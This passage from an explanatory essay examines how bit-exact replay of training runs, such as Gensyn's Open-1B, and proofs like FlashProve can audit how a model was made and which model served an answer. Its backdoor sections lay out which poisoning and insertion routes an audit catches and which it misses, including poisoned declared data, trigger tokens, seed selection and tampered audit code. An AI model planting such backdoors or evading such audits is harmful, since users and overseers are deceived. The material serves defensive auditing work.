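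Determinism with little overhead for the trainer demands more of the auditor, who needs the trainer's type of GPU and software, and normally the same number of GPUs. A government, a rival company, or inspectors in a closed facility stocked with the right chips could meet these requirements, but most volunteers couldn't. A trainer could make auditing easier by fixing and publishing the order in which the cluster adds its gradients, as Gensyn did. As long as the same type of GPU remained available, an auditor could then imitate the whole cluster on a few of them, and the trainer wouldn't have to use RepOps' slower arithmetic.

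Some trainers may already have done most of the work needed to make training reproducible, for their own purposes. Qiang and colleagues, who include researchers at ByteDance, say that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry because it helps engineers find out why a run went wrong. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool for debugging large training runs that compares computations bit for bit. Neither was meant for outside auditors, but a company that can repeat its own steps exactly has fewer technical excuses for refusing an audit that uses the same type of hardware.

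### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores groups of weights, known as experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Small rounding differences matter more in these models because they can change which weights process a token. If two experts score 0.50001 and 0.50000, a change in the last digits can send the token to a different expert. The number of tokens each expert receives also varies from batch to batch, so a library that chooses its method by input size can change the order of addition.

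The training system for DeepSeek-V4, a mixture-of-experts model, is good evidence that developers can train such models deterministically at large scale on fixed hardware. Sending tokens between GPUs only moves data, so it adds no rounding. The remaining work is to fix the order in which the GPUs combine the experts' outputs and gradients.

Matching bits across different hardware is less certain. Open-1B and the models that Rhyner and colleagues trained with CertiSum are all dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Exact arithmetic should in principle also work for mixture-of-experts models, because identical router scores always select the same experts. But the router's arithmetic would have to be exact too, and nobody has yet shown how much overhead that adds to a full training run.

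### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually uses one program, the inference engine, to generate the model's attempts and another to train on them. The training program recalculates the probability of each token and divides it by the probability from the inference engine. If the weights haven't changed, the ratio should be exactly 1, but rounding differences between the programs can change it and so alter the update. For example, if the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.48, the ratio is 0.96.

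Even the same inference engine may give different outputs for the same input. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the main cause is batch size. A busy server processes more requests at once than a quiet one, which changes how its programs group their additions. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which changing the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation shifted a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

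Batch-invariant programs solve this but run more slowly. Rhyner and colleagues list the first ones as taking 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary inference. The developers of SGLang, a popular inference engine, later reduced the overhead to about 34 percent. Another system, LLM-42, checks and redoes work only for requests that need repeatable answers, so its overhead depends on how many there are. That would save little in an audited run, where every attempt must be repeatable.

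These tools have already made whole experiments repeatable. vLLM (2025), the project behind another inference engine, made its engine and a training program match bit for bit while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model earned lower rewards when the two programs used different arithmetic, so exact agreement has benefits beyond auditing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar work with the training system slime. Such a setup can be fragile. vLLM's *Reproducibility* instructions require the user to uninstall FlashAttention-3, switch both programs to deterministic modes and fix the method the GPUs use to exchange data.

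The published systems don't address matching results across different types of hardware. CertiSum could help, but Rhyner and colleagues note that a developer would have to install it in both programs.

An auditor could avoid part of the problem by treating the recorded attempts as ordinary training data. Replaying an update then requires only the text, the rewards and the recorded probabilities. To confirm that the declared model generated the text, the auditor also has to repeat the inference with the right weights and random numbers. The trainer has to record which version of the weights produced each attempt, since many systems keep generating text while the weights are changing. If the model searched the web or ran programs during an attempt, the trainer has to save the results too, because a website may return something different during the audit.

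## What a passed audit establishes about the model

Suppose auditors regenerate Open-1B's starting weights from the seed, replay all 80,957 steps and get a matching hash every time. Suppose they also confirm that the weights on the download page match those in the last training state. The released model is then exactly what the published code produces from the published data with seed 42, because any other influence on the weights would have changed at least one hash. No public record shows that anyone has done this full replay yet.

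A passed audit settles some questions that no test of a finished model can. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether Open-1B trained on their book can search the training mix. If the book isn't there, the model didn't train on it, although it may have trained on web pages that review the book or quote it at length.

Matching hashes can't show where or when the training took place. An auditor's single computer produces the same bits as Gensyn's cluster, so a match is no evidence that the run used 48 GPUs or took 27.8 days.

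Donaghy and colleagues call the hash at the end of their run definitive proof that they trained the model as declared. But the hash is evidence only once people have replayed the steps that lead to it, because anyone can publish a hash.

### Backdoors from undisclosed data

Donaghy and colleagues also say that auditors can now, for the first time, detect backdoors that someone planted with undisclosed data. An auditor who replays an affected step without the hidden documents does get a different hash. Full replay exposes some other attacks too, but not all:

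| How the backdoor gets in | Result of a full replay |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed documents in a batch | Mismatch at that step |
| Secret training or a direct edit to the weights | Mismatch at the step that hides it |
| Altered starting weights | Mismatch with the weights the seed gives |
| Poisoned documents in the declared data | Everything matches |
| A harmful rule in the published training code | Everything matches, but people can read the code |
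| Fine-tuning after the last audited step | Everything matches |
| A different model on the company's servers | Everything matches |

The claim therefore holds for undisclosed data, as long as someone replays the right steps. "For the first time" is more debatable, because Srivastava and colleagues' rounding logs also allow exact replay, though the team tested them only on small runs. Open-1B goes further by offering exact replay of a complete pre-training run that anyone can download.

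A mismatch doesn't tell the auditor whether the cause was a backdoor, a few extra encyclopedia articles or a faulty chip.

### Harmful text in the declared data

Poisoned examples in the declared data pass every check, because the auditor's replay trains on them too. The trainer may not know they are there. Two-thirds of Open-1B's training mix is web pages from the public dataset DCLM-Baseline. Anyone can publish a web page, though it would have to pass the dataset's filters to be included. Gensyn also didn't remove near-duplicates that appear in both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, so one poisoned page could appear in the training data twice.

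Because the data is public, anyone who knows the trigger can find every document that contains it in one pass. Without the trigger, searchers have to recognise suspicious text, and false alarms become a problem. Suppose a detector catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of ordinary ones. In a mix of 332 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would wrongly flag about 332,000. Someone would have to read around 1,300 flagged documents for each poisoned one they found.

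Some poisoned training data would look harmless even to a careful reader. An attacker might write a few hundred product reviews that all mention the same obscure town and recommend the same brand. Each review is ordinary, but together they could teach the model to recommend the brand whenever a user mentions the town.

After a passed audit, the auditor can be certain which documents went into training, but working out what the model learned from them is a separate and much harder job. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases, but they go too far in saying it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

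The audit makes later investigation easier. If someone later discovers a backdoor trigger in the model, the trainer can't secretly remove the documents that introduced it from the dataset, because the hashes would no longer match. Investigators could also find the exact steps at which the model was trained on those documents, since the seed determines the data order.

### Undisclosed trial runs

An auditor starts from the declared seed and recipe and doesn't learn how the trainer chose them. A trainer could complete 20 runs with different seeds, release the best and never mention the others. If benchmark scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will on average score about 1.9 points above a typical run. The released run's hashes would all match, but anyone who repeated the recipe with a new seed would probably get a worse model.

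A trainer could also select for a fault by trying different seeds. If one seed in 20 produced a model that gives bad advice about a certain drug, the trainer would need about 20 runs to get one, which would cost roughly $1.3 million at $64,000 for each run of Open-1B's size. This only works for faults that are fairly common across seeds. A backdoor that responds to one particular phrase would almost never arise by chance, so a trainer who wants one has to put it in the data or the code.

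Gensyn probably did not search for its seed, 42, because that number is a favourite among programmers. But a trainer can also vary other things, such as the learning rate and the mix of sources, and most of this trial and error is honest. Donaghy and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which the gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens, and they explain how they fixed it. Outsiders know about that attempt only because the team reported it.

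Choi and colleagues' method, which derives the seed from the data, makes selection harder but doesn't prevent it. The hash also includes a random number, and a trainer who picks a new one gets a new seed. A stronger version would use a number that the trainer doesn't control:

seed = H(root(data) ‖ H(recipe) ‖ public random number)

The trainer would publish the hashes of the data and recipe first, and the random number could come from the next day's lottery draw. The trainer could then learn from secret trial runs how the recipe usually turns out, but not how the declared run would. The trainer could still abandon a disappointing run and start again with a new draw, so this also requires a public register of every run the trainer starts.

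### What happens before and after the audited steps

A replay reuses the trainer's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, without checking it. Gensyn trained its own, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A dishonest trainer could make an odd phrase a single token, which would give the phrase its own weights and make it a convenient trigger. An auditor can look through the vocabulary for such entries. If the trainer has released the tokenizer's training text, the auditor can also retrain the tokenizer, which takes far less computing than training the model.

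Filters are harder to check because they remove text. Gensyn did little filtering itself. It kept only the FineWeb-Edu pages with an educational score of at least 3 (about a quarter of them), limited the code to permissively licensed files of up to one megabyte, and dropped empty documents. Otherwise it relied on the makers of the source datasets, who used tools such as a trained quality classifier for DCLM-Baseline. If that classifier tended to give low scores to pages that criticise a certain company, few such pages would reach the training data, and nobody could discover this by searching only the pages that remained.

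To check a filter, an auditor needs the classifier and the unfiltered text. To rule out tampering with the classifier, its makers would also have to make its training reproducible, and so would the makers of any model whose judgements it learned from. Eventually the chain reaches pages that someone copied from the web. Replay can't show whether the pages were copied faithfully, but comparing them with an independent copy could.

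The published audit also covers only pre-training. Turning Open-1B into a chatbot requires fine-tuning, and an attacker could add the poisoned examples then. The same method can cover fine-tuning if the developer publishes the examples and the hashes, and the auditor starts from the audited weights. Fine-tuning is usually short enough for one auditor to replay all of it. Any later change to the weights, such as converting them to a smaller number format, needs a similar check.

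### When the audit software is wrong

The trainer and the auditors use the same arithmetic library, so a mistake in it can give both the same wrong answer. In the earlier attempt to train Open-1B, a fault in Gensyn's code for the backward pass of attention produced zero gradients for the queries, one of the sets of numbers that attention compares. An auditor who replayed those steps with the same code would have got the same zeros and a matching hash. The team found the fault by investigating why the gradient kept growing.

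A deliberate fault would be worse. The software could, for instance, leave some weights out of the hash or always report a match. Auditors can test for crude versions of this by changing one token in a batch or one bit in a checkpoint and checking that the audit fails. They can also check that some of the library's results agree with those of ordinary software to several digits.

Outsiders have the training code, the audit tool and a description of RepOps' main conventions. But Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, so Gensyn decides how much of its source code others may read and reuse. The same is true of REE, Gensyn's tool for running finished models, which also uses RepOps. According to Gensyn's documentation, REE's scripts are open source, but REE as a whole is not, and it downloads proprietary components from Gensyn's servers.

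RepOps has no known independent implementation. RepDL, Microsoft's open-source library, can't replace it because it rounds differently. If Gensyn specified every operation precisely enough, someone could write a second version from the specification. Even a very slow version would be useful, because it would need to replay only a few steps, such as one at each batch size and the two places where the run skipped updates. A match on those steps would make an accidental error in RepOps much less likely. It wouldn't rule out a deliberate fault that activates only at a particular step, such as step 50,000, because ruling that out would require replaying the entire run with the second version.

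### From the audited weights to the model that answers

People who run a model on their own computer can check that it is the audited one by hashing the file they downloaded and comparing the result with the audited model's hash. Users of an online service see only its answers. They can't tell whether the service runs the audited model by comparing those answers with a trusted copy's, because online models often give different answers to the same question. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this happens even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token.

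Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that a company could change the model it serves without changing the version number. Tang wants every deployed version to carry a hash and developers to record their safety tests inside secure hardware. Tang would also place a copy of the deployed system in escrow for later release, so that people could check the hash and the test records.

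A cryptographic proof can link an answer to a model without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, then gives each user a zero-knowledge proof that those weights generated the answer.

The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The proofs have to cover only the 17 billion or so that the model uses for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these figures for one H100:

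| Task | Time or size |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, for about 16 million requests | 39 minutes |
| Proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together | Just under 4 minutes |
| Proving one such request alone | About 1 minute |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds |

FlashProve is much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). But a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating the answer, and a request can't be longer than 1,024 tokens. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

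A provider could reduce the extra GPU time by proving only a random sample of answers. With one proof per 1,000 requests, it falls to between 7 and 9.5 percent. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, 29 random proofs would expose this with 95 percent probability. The provider would have to record all its answers before learning which ones it must prove. Sampling would not much help someone who cares about one particular answer, since at that rate it would miss a single substitution 99.9 percent of the time.

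FlashProve's developers have done more than Gensyn to let outsiders trust the checking software. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two programs that check proofs: a fast one, and a slow one written in the proof language Lean. The team proved in Lean that the slow program accepts only what the security theorem allows, and the two programs agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean description and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. No one has formally checked the program that produces the proofs. An error in that program shouldn't let a false answer pass, because the checking program would reject the proof, but the error could leak information about the weights.

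FlashProve shows only that the committed weights produced the answer, so it would accept a backdoored model as readily as a clean one. To link its result to a training audit, someone has to establish that the commitment covers the audited weights. In the test, the commitment covered a 4-bit version of Maverick, so an auditor would also have to check the conversion to four bits. The user also needs to know the full text given to the model, because hidden instructions can change how the same weights respond.

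When the weights are public, it's simpler to generate the answer again. *Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) describes how REE gives the same answer on all supported hardware and issues a receipt with hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and output. Users can validate or verify a receipt. Validating it confirms only that the hashes match the contents, so someone could invent an answer, hash it and create a valid receipt. Verifying it means running the model again and comparing the results, which gives real evidence that the model produced the answer. Gensyn supports models of up to 72 billion parameters. Its list of tested models doesn't include Open-1B, although unlisted models may work.

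*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) also relies on repeating the computation, but on a single type of GPU. The provider publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. If anyone challenges an answer in time, a committee repeats the computation inside secure hardware and votes on whether the bytes match. If the vote goes against the provider, it loses a deposit. One honest checker is enough to detect a false answer, but the penalty depends on honest participants holding at least two-thirds of the voting stake.

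Attestation can also certify the code that is serving users. A user can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and an auditor can later compare it with the published code (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). But certified code can still be unsafe. Miller reports that the routing service OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a test with planted secrets revealed a breach or misuse. One of the three apparently served models only on hardware that supports attestation.

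### Knowing how a model was made and how it behaves

A hospital choosing a model needs to know how well the model answers medical questions. Nobody could tell that by reading 400 billion tokens of training data, even with proof that the model trained on nothing else. The hospital would do better with a well-tested model of unknown origin than with Open-1B, which barely beats guessing on MMLU's exam questions. A passed audit matters more for harms that tests are likely to miss, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

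Auditing the training data also makes test results more informative. Open-1B scores ten points higher than OLMo 2 1B on ARC Challenge, a school science test, possibly because it saw some of the questions during training. An outsider can search the training mix for those questions. If the run has passed a full audit, finding none would rule out word-for-word copies, though not paraphrases. With an open dataset but no audit, the trainer might have used other data as well.

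Evaluators can also use the data to choose what to test, which they would otherwise have to guess. They could list the rare phrases that nearly always appear with the same message, such as the town and the brand in the fake reviews, and try each one in a prompt.

If the model later misbehaves, evaluators can test the published checkpoints to find the 100 steps in which the behaviour started, then look up the training data used in those steps. They can also restart training from the checkpoint before a suspicious document, replacing the document with neutral text of the same length. Deleting it instead would shift all the text after it, because Open-1B's software joins documents end to end and cuts them into windows of equal length. If the behaviour disappears with several different replacements, the document was very probably a cause.
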